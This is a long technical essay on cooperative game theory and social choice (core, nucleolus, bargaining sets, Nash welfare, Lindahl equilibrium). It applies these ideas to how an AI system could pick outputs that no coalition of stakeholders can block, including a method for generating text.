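Suppose each coalition expects outsiders to keep acting in their own interest, as in the Nash equilibrium. Player 3 can then get 15 without joining any agreement, so it will block anything that gives it less. To give player 3 at least 15, players 1 and 2 must either both stay with option 1 or put some weight on option 3. If they both stay with option 1, they get 5 each and block the outcome by switching to option 2. If they put weight on option 3, they can move that weight to option 2, and each gains 1 for every full unit they move. Every outcome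 is therefore blocked, including the (6, 6, 17) that results when players 1 and 2 choose option 3. All three players do better under that outcome than by acting separately.

The problem arises because player 3 expects players 1 and 2 to act separately after it leaves, even though they would do better to cooperate. If player 3 allows for their cooperation, it can count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is in the core. Treutlein therefore suggests a different fallback for bargaining, which is the best payoff each player could get alone if the others made the efficient arrangement that was worst for that player. In this example, that payoff is 5 for each player.

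### Majority power over several issues

Two of the ways Demange gives to avoid a Condorcet cycle are to require larger majorities and to restrict the preferences people may have. The best-known restriction, single-peaked preferences, applies when the options lie along a line. Each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, under this restriction, no majority prefers another option to the median voter's favourite. The three letters about the street fit this pattern, since they ask for it to be closed always, at weekends or never. If the residents are lined up in order of their favourites, the two in the middle are both among the six who want A, so no majority will replace A with another letter.

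Demange proves a broader result about people whose characteristics lie on a line or on a branching tree. If two people agree that one option is better than another, everyone between them must agree too. Some option is then always unblocked, under majority rule and under any other rule that never gives two separate groups the power to decide. (The result also covers certain networks with loops.)

With two or more issues, stability becomes rare. For example, three organisations might have to choose how cautious an assistant is and how detailed its answers are, with both measured as changes from the present settings. Organisation 1 wants (0, 0), organisation 2 wants (4, 0) and organisation 3 wants (0, 4). Each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal, and any two can decide the outcome.

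If the policy is not on the straight line between two organisations' ideals, both organisations gain by moving it to the nearest point on that line. This holds for every pair, so a stable policy would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle formed by the ideals, and no such point exists.

The votes can also end in a policy that nobody wants. In the table below, two of the three organisations prefer each policy to the one above it.

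| Policy | Distance from 1's ideal | Distance from 2's ideal | Distance from 3's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (1, −0.9) | 1.35 | 3.13 | 5.00 |
| (4.8, 2.9) | 5.61 | 3.01 | 4.92 |
| (−4.7, 2.9) | 5.52 | 9.17 | 4.83 |

Organisations 1 and 2 support the first change, 2 and 3 the second, and 1 and 3 the third. After three votes, all three organisations are further from their ideals than when they started.

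Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable policy typically requires one voter to want exactly that policy and the others to form pairs whose members want to move it in opposite directions. A small change in one person's ideal can destroy this symmetry. In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved that when people judge policies by their distance from an ideal and no policy is stable, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Whoever chooses the order of the votes then has great power over the result. Norman Schofield extended the analysis to other kinds of preferences in 1978.

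### How many options a voting rule can handle

Kenjiro Nakamura found a limit that applies without any assumption about lines or distances. Call a coalition winning if it can impose any option it likes. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. When the number of options is finite, some option is unblocked for every possible set of acyclic preferences if and only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, or somebody belongs to every winning coalition and so has a veto. (Acyclic preferences are those in which no individual goes round in a circle.)

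Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, give a simple formula for rules that only count votes. If there are n people and any q of them can decide, the guarantee holds when

(number of options) × (n − q) < n.

A cycle through all the options needs one winning coalition for each step. Each coalition leaves out at most n − q people. If the coalitions leave out fewer than n people in total, at least one person belongs to all of them. That person would have to prefer each option in the cycle to the one before it, which is impossible if their preferences are acyclic.

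For the ten residents, the limits are as follows.

| Votes needed | People who can be left out | Most options with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | Any number |

Requiring six votes to replace a letter thus does not guarantee a stable choice among three letters. The residents in the example have a stable letter because they fall into two camps, one of which has six members. Suppose a different street must choose among letters P, Q and R. Four people rank them P, Q, R, three rank them Q, R, P, and three rank them R, P, Q. Seven people prefer P to Q, seven prefer Q to R, and six prefer R to P, so whichever letter is current, at least six people can replace it with another. If a change needed seven votes, P would survive, because only six people prefer R to P.

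Ishikawa and Nakamura's formula also covers rules under which some options need more votes than others. Stability is guaranteed if the differences between n and the number of votes each option needs add up to less than n. With ten people, two options that need six votes each and a third that needs nine give 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, which is less than 10. A group could therefore keep simple majorities for two ordinary policies and still guarantee stability by requiring near-unanimity for a third, more drastic one.

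When there are at least as many options as people, a rule that needs the same number of votes for every option can guarantee an unblocked outcome only if it requires unanimity. If the number of votes needed varies by option, at least one option must still need everyone's vote. Under a weaker rule, a particular group may agree enough to avoid a cycle, but the rule can't guarantee it.

### Which of these features an AI's decisions have

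A language model can produce far more replies than a group has members, and the replies can differ in caution, detail, tone and political slant. If any majority of the stakeholders could dictate the reply, there would be little reason to expect a stable one when stakeholders disagree about more than one of these qualities. The instability would come largely from giving complete control to just over half of the group, so a developer can avoid some of it by giving coalitions less power.

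Even if coalitions have less power, every outcome may still be blocked when the choice is indivisible. When each resident controls a tenth of the decision, the six can secure 0.6 each and the four can secure 0.4 each. The two groups make up the whole street, so in a balanced game some outcome would give everyone at least that much. None of the three letters does. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B would, so allowing lotteries removes this particular failure. Lotteries also give the game Treutlein's additive form, since each tenth of the probability contributes separately to everyone's expected utility.

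Many of an AI's decisions are easier to divide than one letter to a council, because a model that answers thousands of questions can follow one group's preference in some answers and another's in the rest. How much this helps depends on what people object to. Someone who would like shorter answers gains from every short one, but someone who thinks the model should never assist with a certain task may gain very little if it assists half as often. Other decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), happen only once.

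Shared costs favour stability. Suppose that each of ten organisations would gain 5 from having a model, that building one costs 12 however many of them use it, and that they can pay one another. Together they gain 50 − 12 = 38, or 3.8 each. Nine of them alone would gain 33, or about 3.67 each, and three would gain only 1 each, so an equal division is in the core. Ray shows more generally that paying for a public good has this structure when utility is transferable, because a newcomer adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a small one. But this only makes an agreement about costs stable. If three of the ten can't use the model because of how it behaves, paying 12 for their own may be their best option.

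Harm to outsiders is harder to deal with, and AI systems that act for companies or governments are likely to cause it. Two suppliers that use a shared agent to stop competing could harm their customer as players 1 and 2 harm player 3. An agent that also acted for the customer would have to decide whether the customer may count on continued competition as a fallback. If so, there may be no stable agreement, as in Treutlein's game. Demange writes that there are no general results about stability when one coalition's actions affect the others.

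## Choosing when no outcome, or too many outcomes, are unblocked

When coalitions block every option, an AI system still has to choose one. It could choose the option that gives coalitions the least to complain about. In games with transferable utility, a coalition's complaint is its *excess*, the amount it could earn by leaving minus what its members get if they stay. In the core, no coalition has a positive excess.

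The ε-core relaxes this requirement by a fixed amount ε (epsilon). It contains every division that gives each coalition S, except the grand coalition, at least v(S) − ε. As *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes, some division always passes if ε is large enough. The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which at least one division passes.

For the three players who earn 12 together and 10 in any pair, each pair must now get at least 10 − ε. Adding the three conditions gives 2 × 12 ≥ 30 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 2. At ε = 2 every pair gets exactly 8, which leaves 4 for the third player, so the least core contains only the equal division. If a pair had to pay 2 to leave, for example in legal fees, no pair would have a reason to leave this division.

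The balanced weights from Bondareva and Shapley's theorem give the same number. The weighted sum for the three pairs is 15, which exceeds 12 by 3. The weights add up to 1.5, and 3 divided by 1.5 is 2.

The least core also helps when the core is large, provided ε can be negative, as in *On the closest balanced game* (2026). Some definitions don't allow this. In the example of Mary and her two junior partners, Mary can get anything from 50 to 110 in the core. The smallest possible ε is −17.5, so every coalition gets at least 17.5 more than it could earn by leaving. The only division that achieves this gives Mary 80 and each junior partner 27.5.

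The least core can also contain many divisions. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 8 together, all three players earn 10, and no other coalition earns anything. The least core gives player 3 exactly 1, but players 1 and 2 can split the other 9 in any way that leaves each with at least 1. David Schmeidler's nucleolus, from 1969, continues this procedure by minimizing the next largest excess, then the one after that, and so on. In this example, the resulting division is 4.5, 4.5 and 1. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) gives the general result that the nucleolus of a TU game exists and is unique when the permitted divisions form a closed, bounded and convex set. The nucleolus also lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

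A coalition that loses by these rules can object to how they measure its loss. An excess of 2 is a loss of 1 for each member of a pair, but only 0.22 for each member of a nine-person coalition. Measuring losses per member would shift the advantage from large coalitions to small ones, and the theory doesn't settle which measure is fairer. *On the closest balanced game* instead proposes making the smallest change to the amounts coalitions can earn that leaves the core non-empty. A coalition could then complain that the altered amount is not what it can really earn.

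### Losses without a common unit

Without payments, a coalition has no total to subtract ε from. We could instead let it block only if it can raise every member's utility by more than ε. Suppose the model must send one of the three letters and each resident controls a tenth of the decision. The four could gain 0.4 each by blocking A. The six could gain 0.6 each by blocking B but only 0.05 each by blocking C, so C is the closest to being stable.

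This comparison depends on the scales used for the utilities. Take the three organisations with cyclic preferences over X, Y and Z, whose utilities originally run from 0 to 1. The smallest possible ε is one sixth, and only the lottery that gives each policy an equal chance achieves it. Multiplying all of organisation 1's utilities by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged, even over lotteries, but makes its gains look ten times larger, so they exceed ε more easily. The rule then selects a lottery with chances of about 48 percent for X, 33 percent for Y and 19 percent for Z. Organisation 1's expected utility, on its old scale, rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

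Setting everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0 would prevent this manipulation, but it would treat an organisation that hardly cares about the choice like one whose survival depends on it. With transferable utility, ε can at least be measured in money.

### Objections that have an answer

If players 1 and 2 reject the equal division of 12 to take 5 each, player 3 can respond by offering player 2 the same 5 and keeping the other 5. Under the bargaining set, which Aumann and Michael Maschler proposed in 1964, an objection that can be answered this way does not rule out a division.

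*Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) gives Bezalel Peleg's version of the bargaining set, which also works without payments. Player i objects against player j by naming a coalition that includes i but not j and can make all its members better off than they are under the proposal. Player j counters by naming a coalition that includes j but not i. This coalition must give members of both coalitions at least what the objection offers them, and its other members at least what the proposal does. A proposal is in the bargaining set if it is efficient, it gives everyone at least what they could get alone, and every objection to it has a counter-objection.

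Only the equal division of 12 passes. To get more than 4, player 1 has to offer player 2 less than 6, and player 3 can match that and still keep more than 4. If the division is 5, 5 and 2, player 3 can offer 5.5 to player 2 and keep 4.5. Player 1 can't match that offer without dropping from 5 to 4.5.

According to *The Bargaining Set and Coalition Formation* (Shimomura, 2021), the bargaining set is never empty in games with transferable utility (TU). It can be empty when the organisations cannot pay each other. Suppose the three organisations consider a lottery that gives X, Y and Z equal chances, which is worth 0.5 to each. Organisation 1 can raise an objection against organisation 3 by joining organisation 2 in a lottery with a 10 percent chance of X and a 90 percent chance of Y, worth 0.55 to organisation 1 and 0.9 to organisation 2. To answer the objection, organisation 3 would have to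 offer organisation 2 at least 0.9, but it would then get at most 0.2, less than the 0.5 it gets from equal chances. Every other lottery also faces an objection that cannot be answered, so the bargaining set is empty.

The equal lottery survives under Andreu Mas-Colell's version, because organisation 3 can respond by recruiting organisation 1, the objector. A 75 percent chance of X and a 25 percent chance of Z would give them 0.625 and 0.75. But Shimomura reports that Mas-Colell's bargaining set can be very large and, without payments, may contain no efficient outcome.

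The bargaining set also includes everything in the core, so it can't narrow down a core that is already too large. Players 1 and 2 can fairly ask why they must accept 4 each, when they could have 5, just because player 3 might make an offer. There may be an answer to that offer too, but the definition doesn't take that into account.

Yang (2023), in *Partition-based Stability of Coalitional Games*, proposes a different filter for TU games, in which a break-up counts only if every group it creates would gain. The equal division of 12 passes because the third player would fall from 4 to 0. Yang suggests that this can explain why some bad marriages last. The example also points to an objection, that whoever depends most on the others can prevent them from leaving. Yang proves that every TU game has a stable arrangement if the players can divide into separate groups, which may matter when stakeholders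 could use separate AI systems.

### Objections from coalitions that would fall apart

A coalition that leaves might itself split up. In *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, Ray (1989) therefore counts only objections from credible coalitions. A single player is always credible. A larger coalition is credible if it can secure some result that no credible coalition within it would block.

This seems to allow fewer objections, but Ray proves that it leaves the core unchanged. Suppose a coalition blocks an outcome but isn't credible. Then some smaller, credible coalition within it can block the result the larger one wanted. The smaller coalition's members would do better than under that result, which was already better for them than the original outcome, so they can block the original outcome themselves.

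Credibility makes the core easier to defend but leaves an AI with no outcome to choose when the core is empty. In the game with 10 and 12, every pair is credible because a player who left the pair would get nothing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's stable sets allow for later objections by coalitions of any kind. *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core* (2026) sets out the two conditions. No outcome in a stable set may block another outcome in it, and for every outcome outside the set, some outcome inside must block it. (One outcome blocks another if a coalition prefers the first and can secure its own part of it.)

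In the game with 10 and 12, one stable set contains every division that gives any two players the same amount, between 5 and 6, and the third player the rest. These divisions range from 5, 5 and 2 to 6, 6 and 0. The equal division is outside the set because 5, 5 and 2 blocks it. Other stable sets exist, and the theory gives no rule for choosing a set or a division within it.

Sometimes no stable set exists. With only X, Y and Z to choose from, a set of two policies fails because one blocks the other. The set containing only X fails because X blocks Y but not Z, and the other single policies fail in the same way. William Lucas showed in 1968, using a ten-player game, that a stable set may not exist even with payments. Stable sets do exist in some special cases. *A characterization of the von Neumann and Morgenstern stable set* (2026) proves that there is exactly one in markets where each person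 matches with at most one partner, and *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems* (2026) proves existence for a model of workers and jobs with payments.

An outcome can belong to a stable set even if a coalition can block it, as long as some outcome in the set would block the result. Ray reports an objection from John Harsanyi and Michael Chwe that the coalition may want to act anyway, because it may like where the sequence ends. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 start with 5, 5 and 2. Player 3 can offer 5.5 to player 1 and keep 4.5, leaving 2 for player 2. Players 2 and 3 can then leave and take 5 each, which leaves 2 for player 1, who helped with the first move. Player 3 has gone from 2 to 5 by making an objection that doesn't count under the theory.

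### Bargaining within the core

When the core contains many outcomes, an AI needs a way to choose among them. Vohra and Ray's solution picks the unblocked outcome with the largest product of people's gains over their fallbacks, xᵢ − dᵢ. To allow for unequal bargaining power, it can raise each gain to the power of a positive weight γᵢ before multiplying. The weights must be equal if the theory is to treat everyone alike.

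If all ten residents must agree on a letter and having no letter is worth 0, then A, B and C are all in the core. The product is zero for A and B because each leaves somebody with no gain, so the solution picks C. Changing the units of somebody's utility would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

For Mary and the juniors, the fallbacks are 50, 10 and 10. Dividing the remaining 65 equally gives Mary 71.67 and each junior 31.67. Mary and either junior could leave and earn 90 together, but they already get 103.33, so their threat has no effect. The division would be the same if each of these pairs could earn 100, but at 110 it would change to 85 for Mary and 25 for each junior. By contrast, raising Mary's own fallback from 50 to 53 would add 2 to her share.

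Threats therefore work only as constraints. Vohra and Ray quote an argument by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton that an individual's threat to take an outside option is credible only if the individual would do better by leaving than by staying. By the same reasoning, a coalition's threat is not credible if the coalition would lose by carrying it out.

It can also apply to Mary alone. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish what a person gets while no agreement exists from what they could get by going elsewhere. Suppose the partners earn nothing while they argue, so their fallbacks are 0 and Mary's 50 is only a threat. The solution would then be 45 each, but Mary would leave rather than accept that, so she gets 50 and each junior gets 42.5. Whether Mary gets 50 or 71.67 depends entirely on which description of a breakdown is right.

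Vohra and Ray derive their treatment of threats from a new *expansion axiom*. Suppose only two outcomes are possible, no threat blocks either, and the solution includes the first. The axiom requires that there be some way to multiply each person's payoff in both outcomes by a factor above 1, leaving the threats unchanged, so that the solution still includes the first. Repeating this step makes the threats negligible compared with the payoffs, so the first outcome must also be acceptable when there are no threats. Threats too weak to block either outcome therefore can't influence the choice between them.

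One of their examples compares the outcomes (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). Players 1 and 2 have a joint threat that is too weak to block either outcome. A rule that still credited them for the threat, by subtracting 1 from each of their payoffs, would rank the outcomes equally, since 2 × 2 × 1 = 1 × 1 × 4. But enlarging the payoffs by any amount breaks the tie in favour of the second outcome, so the rule violates the axiom. Without the credit, the products are 9 and 16, so the second outcome already wins at the original payoffs.

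Vohra and Ray consider the axiom natural and weak, but leave readers to judge it. Someone who believes a group deserves credit for what it could have done has a reason to reject the axiom, because that credit would matter less as everyone's payoffs grew. People with low weights have a different reason to object, because the axioms allow unequal weights but don't specify who should set them.

### When departing coalitions must bargain too

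If the core is empty, this solution gives no outcome. Vohra and Ray therefore also consider a version in which a coalition that leaves must divide its earnings by the same bargaining rule as everyone else. In the game with 10 and 12, if weights are equal, fallbacks are 0 and utility is transferable, any two players who leave must take 5 each, so they can no longer agree on 5.5 and 4.5. The table compares this version with the earlier rules.

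| Rule | Any pair earns 10, all three earn 12 | Players 1 and 2 earn 8, all three earn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 4, 4, 4 | 4.5, 4.5, 1 |
| Largest product within the core | No outcome | 4, 4, 2 |
| Largest product, with departing coalitions bound by the same rule | 5, 5, 2 in any order | 4, 3, 3 or 3, 4, 3 |

For TU games, Vohra and Ray prove that the last rule always gives an efficient outcome if two separate coalitions never lose by merging into the grand coalition and players keep the same relative weights in every coalition. With equal weights, the rule brings players as close to equality as the remaining threats allow.

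The guarantee comes from limiting what coalitions may do. In the second game, a player who gets 3 could offer 4.5 to the player who gets 4 and keep 3.5, and both would gain. The rule excludes this offer because the split is unequal, even though the core of this game isn't empty. In the first game, one player gets 2 while two identical players get 5, and the rule doesn't determine which player gets 2.

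The guarantee doesn't extend to games without payments. With only X, Y and Z available, each pair of organisations still blocks one policy, so no policy is unblocked. Allowing lotteries solves the problem in this case. If disagreement is worth 0 to everyone, organisations 1 and 2 would settle on Y by themselves, which gives organisation 1 0.5. It gets the same from the equal lottery, so it has no reason to leave. The same holds for the other pairs, and the equal lottery has the largest product of utilities.

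Effects on outsiders can also undo the guarantee, even with payments. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three identical countries all benefit when any of them controls pollution. Together they gain 10.39 if all three cooperate. But a country that leaves can expect the other two to keep cooperating, and gets 3.50 by benefiting from their efforts while doing less itself. Keeping all three in the agreement would take at least 10.49, so the largest agreement that can last covers only two countries, even though all three would produce more together.

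## Giving each group a proportional share of the decision

If each of the ten residents is entitled to a tenth of the decision, coalitions block each of the three letters, but at least one lottery over them is left unblocked. *Fair mixing* (2017), a paper on making group decisions by lottery, gives each of n people 1/n of the decision power. A coalition of s people can pool their shares and insist on a lottery of their choice with probability s/n. Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, describe the same kind of entitlement in terms of money. Each voter has one dollar, and a coalition has a valid objection if its members can afford something they all prefer.

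### The ex-ante core

As before, a coalition that leaves counts the probability outside its own share as worth nothing. Write uᵢ(p) for the utility that stakeholder i expects from lottery p. A coalition S blocks p if there is another lottery q such that

(|S|/n) × uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every member i of S,

and at least one member gains strictly. The ex-ante core is the set of lotteries that no coalition can block in this way. "Ex ante" means that people judge the lottery before the draw. Blair and Larson take this definition from Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, who point out what it implies for the smallest and largest coalitions. Each person must get at least 1/n of the utility of their favourite outcome, and the lottery must be Pareto efficient.

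Letting everyone use their own share for their favourite satisfies the first requirement but can fail the second. In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) give an example in which about half of a town values one project at 0.6, the other half values a second project at 0.6, and everyone values a third at 0.4. Splitting the budget between the two favourites gives each person 0.3, but spending it all on the third project would give each person 0.4. The residents have the same problem. If each puts a tenth of the probability on their favourite letter, A has a 60 percent chance and B has 40 percent, but all ten can do better if some of the probability goes to the compromise, C.

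### Why the largest product of utilities is in the core

A lottery in the ex-ante core always exists if no one's utility for any outcome is negative and everyone has positive utility for at least one outcome. The lottery that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities, is then in the core.

Let p be that lottery. It gives everyone a positive utility, because a lottery that gives every outcome some chance already has a positive product. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. Now take any other lottery q and move a small amount of probability from p to q. The sum of the logarithms starts to change at the rate

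sum over everyone of (uᵢ(q) − uᵢ(p)) / uᵢ(p).

This rate can't be positive, since p already has the highest sum. Each of the n terms equals uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) − 1, so

sum over everyone of uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) ≤ n.

Suppose some coalition S could use q to block p. By the definition of blocking, uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) would be at least n/|S| for every member of S, and more than that for at least one. The members' ratios would then add up to more than n. The other stakeholders' ratios can't be negative, so the sum over everyone would also exceed n. This contradicts the inequality, so no coalition can block p.

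The theorem also settles the case of the three organisations with cyclic preferences. Organisations 1 and 2 could block the equal lottery over X, Y and Z when any pair had complete control. When they control only two thirds of the probability, the same plan gives them about 0.42 and 0.5, and no other plan gives both of them at least the 0.5 they already have.

### One ninth and eight ninths

Suppose the residents' lottery gives A a chance of a and C the rest. Each of the six expects 0.55 + 0.45a, and each of the four expects 0.55(1 − a). The product of all ten utilities is largest when

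2.7 / (0.55 + 0.45a) = 4 / (1 − a),

which gives a = 1/9. The model should therefore write letter A with probability 1/9 and letter C with probability 8/9. Each of the six expects 0.6, and each of the four expects about 0.489.

The inequality in the proof confirms that B should have no chance. When we switch from this lottery to A for certain, the ratios add up to 6 × 1/0.6 = 10. For C the sum is 5.5 + 4.5 = 10, and for B it is 4 × 1/0.489, or about 8.2. Every other lottery is a mixture of these three letters, so none can have a sum above 10.

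Other lotteries over A and C are also in the ex-ante core. The six can claim 0.6 each and the four can claim 0.4 each, so the chance of A can be anything from 1/9 to 3/11. A coalition that includes members of both camps but not everyone has no objection to an efficient lottery, since it would have to match that lottery with only part of the probability. The product is largest when the chance of A is 1/9, the end of the range that suits the four best. They still get less than the 0.55 they would get if the model always chose C, because the six are entitled to more than C gives them.

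The four might object that their favourite letter, B, has no chance under the lottery over A and C. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* defines a "procedural core" that addresses this objection by measuring only how much probability goes to each person's favourite. By that measure the four have a share of zero, which they could raise to 0.4. For the residents, the only lottery in the procedural core gives A a 60 percent chance and B a 40 percent chance. The six still get 0.6 each, but the four get 0.4 each, almost 0.09 less than under the lottery over A and C. Nobody benefits from the change, though someone who values having a say for its own sake might still accept it.

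### Paying for a shared decision

In 1970, the economist Duncan Foley described an imaginary market that leads to the same lottery. Each resident has a budget of one tenth with which to buy probability for the letters. One unit of probability costs one unit of money, and the residents share that cost at personal prices. Foley named the result a Lindahl equilibrium, after the economist Erik Lindahl. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, give its conditions:

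- Everyone can afford their part of the cost at their own prices.
- Nobody could afford a combination of letters that they like better.
- The residents' prices for a letter add up to 1 if it has any chance, and to no more than 1 if it has none.

The following prices support the lottery over A and C.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 0.167 | 0 | 0.092 |
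| Each of the four | 0 | 0.205 | 0.113 |
| All ten together | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |

The six pay for all of A's probability and for 0.489 of C's. The four spend their whole 0.4 on C.

An equilibrium of this kind is in the core under strict blocking. If every member of a coalition preferred some other combination, it would cost each of them more than their budget, since otherwise they would have chosen it. But the members' prices for any letter add up to at most 1, so a combination that uses only the coalition's share of the probability can't cost more than the members' combined budgets.

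Fain, Goel and Munagala proved that when utilities are linear, as expected utilities from lotteries are, the Lindahl equilibrium is exactly the outcome that maximizes the product of people's utilities. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) states the same equivalence for lotteries and adds that if several lotteries maximize the product, each person's expected utility is the same in all of them. The result also holds for unequal budgets if each person's utility is raised to the power of their budget before multiplying. A company that paid for half of a shared AI system could therefore have half of the influence, if the others agreed that payment should count.

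A simple procedure can find the equilibrium. In each round, everyone divides their budget among the options in proportion to the utility they currently get from each. If the residents start from equal chances, the first round gives A 39 percent, B 26 percent and C 35 percent, and later rounds gradually move B's share and most of A's to C. Kroer and Peters show that after t rounds with m options, the logarithm of the product is within log(m)/t of its maximum, when the budgets add up to 1.

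How much difference proportional shares make depends on how preferences divide. Fain, Goel and Munagala analysed seven elections in which residents voted on local spending. In almost all of them, an approximate core outcome, rounded to whole projects, funded the same projects as maximising total utility, possibly because voters' preferences were largely independent of one another. On the street, a fixed minority disagrees with a fixed majority, so the two methods produce different outcomes.

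People also have a reason to lie in this market, because anyone who claims to get nothing from a shared option avoids paying for it. Fain, Goel and Munagala call this the classic free-rider problem. Suppose one of the six falsely reports that C is worth 0. The largest product then gives A a 55 percent chance and B about 34 percent, and reduces the compromise, C, to 11 percent. The liar's true expected utility rises only from 0.6 to 0.611, while the expected utility of each of the four falls from 0.489 to 0.4.

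People need to know the others' preferences quite precisely to be sure of gaining by lying. Fain, Goel and Munagala also construct a randomised method that nearly removes the incentive to lie when there are many more people than options, but this would be little help to three companies sharing an agent.

### When an option has a limit

Maximising the product can fail if the group can use only a limited amount of some option. Kroer and Peters give an example about public projects that applies equally well to an AI system's time. Three organisations share six hours a day and are entitled to two hours each. Organisations 1 and 2 both benefit from a shared task, which can use at most three hours. Each organisation also has a task that only it cares about. Every useful hour is worth 1.

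The product is largest when three hours go to the shared task and three to organisation 3's own task, which gives everyone 3. But organisations 1 and 2 are entitled to four hours between them. They could spend three on the shared task and half an hour on each of their own, which would give them 3.5 each. Goel and colleagues explain, for a similar case, that a popular option makes its supporters well off, so the product rises faster if the remaining resources go to somebody else. The supporters therefore lose part of their share because they agree.

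The Lindahl equilibrium gives 3.5 each to organisations 1 and 2 and leaves organisation 3 with 2. Not everyone will find this fairer than giving each organisation 3. The objection to equal results also depends on giving a coalition a share of the hours. If organisations 1 and 2 could plan all six hours but had to count only two thirds of the resulting utility, they would each get two thirds of 4.5, which is 3, and would have no objection. For lotteries without limits, the two definitions are equivalent.

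Until recently, researchers knew that equilibria existed in such cases but had no efficient way to find them. Kroer and Peters solved this problem with a different optimisation. Write bᵢⱼ for what person i pays towards option j, vᵢⱼ for how much i values it, and xⱼ for the total that everyone pays towards it. The program maximises the sum, over all people and the options they value, of

bᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ log(bᵢⱼ/xⱼ),

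while keeping each person within their budget and each option within its limit. The first part favours spending on what people value. The second part is larger when each person pays a smaller fraction of an option's cost, so it favours options that people pay for together. Without limits, the program finds the same outcome as the largest product. With limits, it still finds a Lindahl equilibrium, after a harmless rescaling of the values. This matters for an AI whose developer caps how often it may use a particular style or take a particular side.

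### From a lottery to a language model

Blair and Larson apply the theorem to text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the statements it could write form a tree. Each point is an unfinished text, each branch adds a token, and each complete path is a finished statement.

To measure preferences, Blair and Larson give every participant a language model that imitates that person, for example because its prompt contains the person's written opinion. The participant's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it. The algorithm has three steps:

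1. Calculate every participant's utility for every complete statement.
2. Find the lottery over statements with the largest product of expected utilities.
3. Convert the lottery into probabilities for each next token. At any point in the tree, a token's probability is the total probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total for all statements that pass through that point.

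Suppose letters A and C both begin "Please close the street" and B begins "Please keep". The model would always start with "Please close the street", then continue with "permanently" one time in nine and "at weekends" otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original lottery, so the model's output is also in the ex-ante core.

Blair and Larson also measure how easily coalitions can block other ways of generating text. For each coalition, they calculate the largest factor by which it could multiply every member's utility, using only its proportional share of the probability. The score, α*, is the highest factor for any coalition. A score above 1 means some coalition can make all its members strictly better off. Always sending letter C has a score of about 1.09, because the six could raise their utility from 0.55 to 0.6.

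The test used a tree with three possible tokens at each step and statements four tokens long. Random vectors stood in for the tokens and the participants. Blair and Larson varied how polarised the participants were, from complete indifference between tokens to strong preferences for particular ones. They compared three policies:

- The policy with the largest product had a score of 1 at every level of polarisation.
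- A policy that gave every statement the same chance became steadily easier to block as polarisation increased.
- A policy that always wrote the statement with the highest total utility became highly blockable.

The theorem already guaranteed the result for the largest product, so the comparison mainly shows how badly the other two policies can fail.

The tree contained only 3⁴ = 81 statements. With three choices per step and 50 tokens, there would be about 7 × 10²³, and the algorithm has to consider every one. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens, which leaves fewer statements to compare. The result is then in the core only relative to the remaining statements. If this step removed letter C, the model would choose A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and no coalition could object that a compromise was missing. Blair and Larson compare the missing statements to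 people who don't run in an election, and prove that the resulting loss in the product can be arbitrarily large.

The guarantee also depends on accurate imitation of each participant. In a separate test using 42 people's opinions on abortion, Blair and Larson checked whether a model prompted with a person's opinion could predict how that person rated five statements. The predictions improved as the model saw more of the opinion, but their correlation with the actual ratings remained somewhat low. Blair and Larson recommend using the output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

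Using probabilities as utilities can also work against compromise. Suppose two participants each have a model that would write their own side's statement with probability 0.1, the other side's with probability 0.0001, and a compromise with probability 0.01. A coin toss between the two sides gives each participant an expected utility of about 0.05, five times the value of the compromise, so the algorithm chooses the coin toss. If utility were the logarithm of the probability (to base 10), the coin toss would be worth −2.5 to each and the compromise −2, so both would prefer the compromise. Blair and Larson use logarithms when they look for a single statement, but the product requires nonnegative utilities.

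### Where zero lies

Nobody gains by exaggerating their whole scale, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change the ex-ante core, but adding a constant can change it. Suppose each resident values even their least liked letter 0.5 more than sending nothing. Setting zero to mean sending nothing raises every value in the example by 0.5, and maximizing the product then gives A a 21 percent chance instead of 11 percent. If every value rises by 4.4 or more, the model always chooses A.

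The residents' preferences among the letters do not change. But a coalition that leaves counts the rest of the probability as worth zero, so it loses more by leaving when zero represents a worse outcome. With an increase of 4.4, the four get 4.4 each from A, while 40 percent of the probability on B would give them only 2.16 each. A developer who uses the ex-ante core therefore has to decide whether zero represents a refusal to answer, each person's least liked answer or something else, and can shift the result towards the majority by choosing a very bad outcome as zero.

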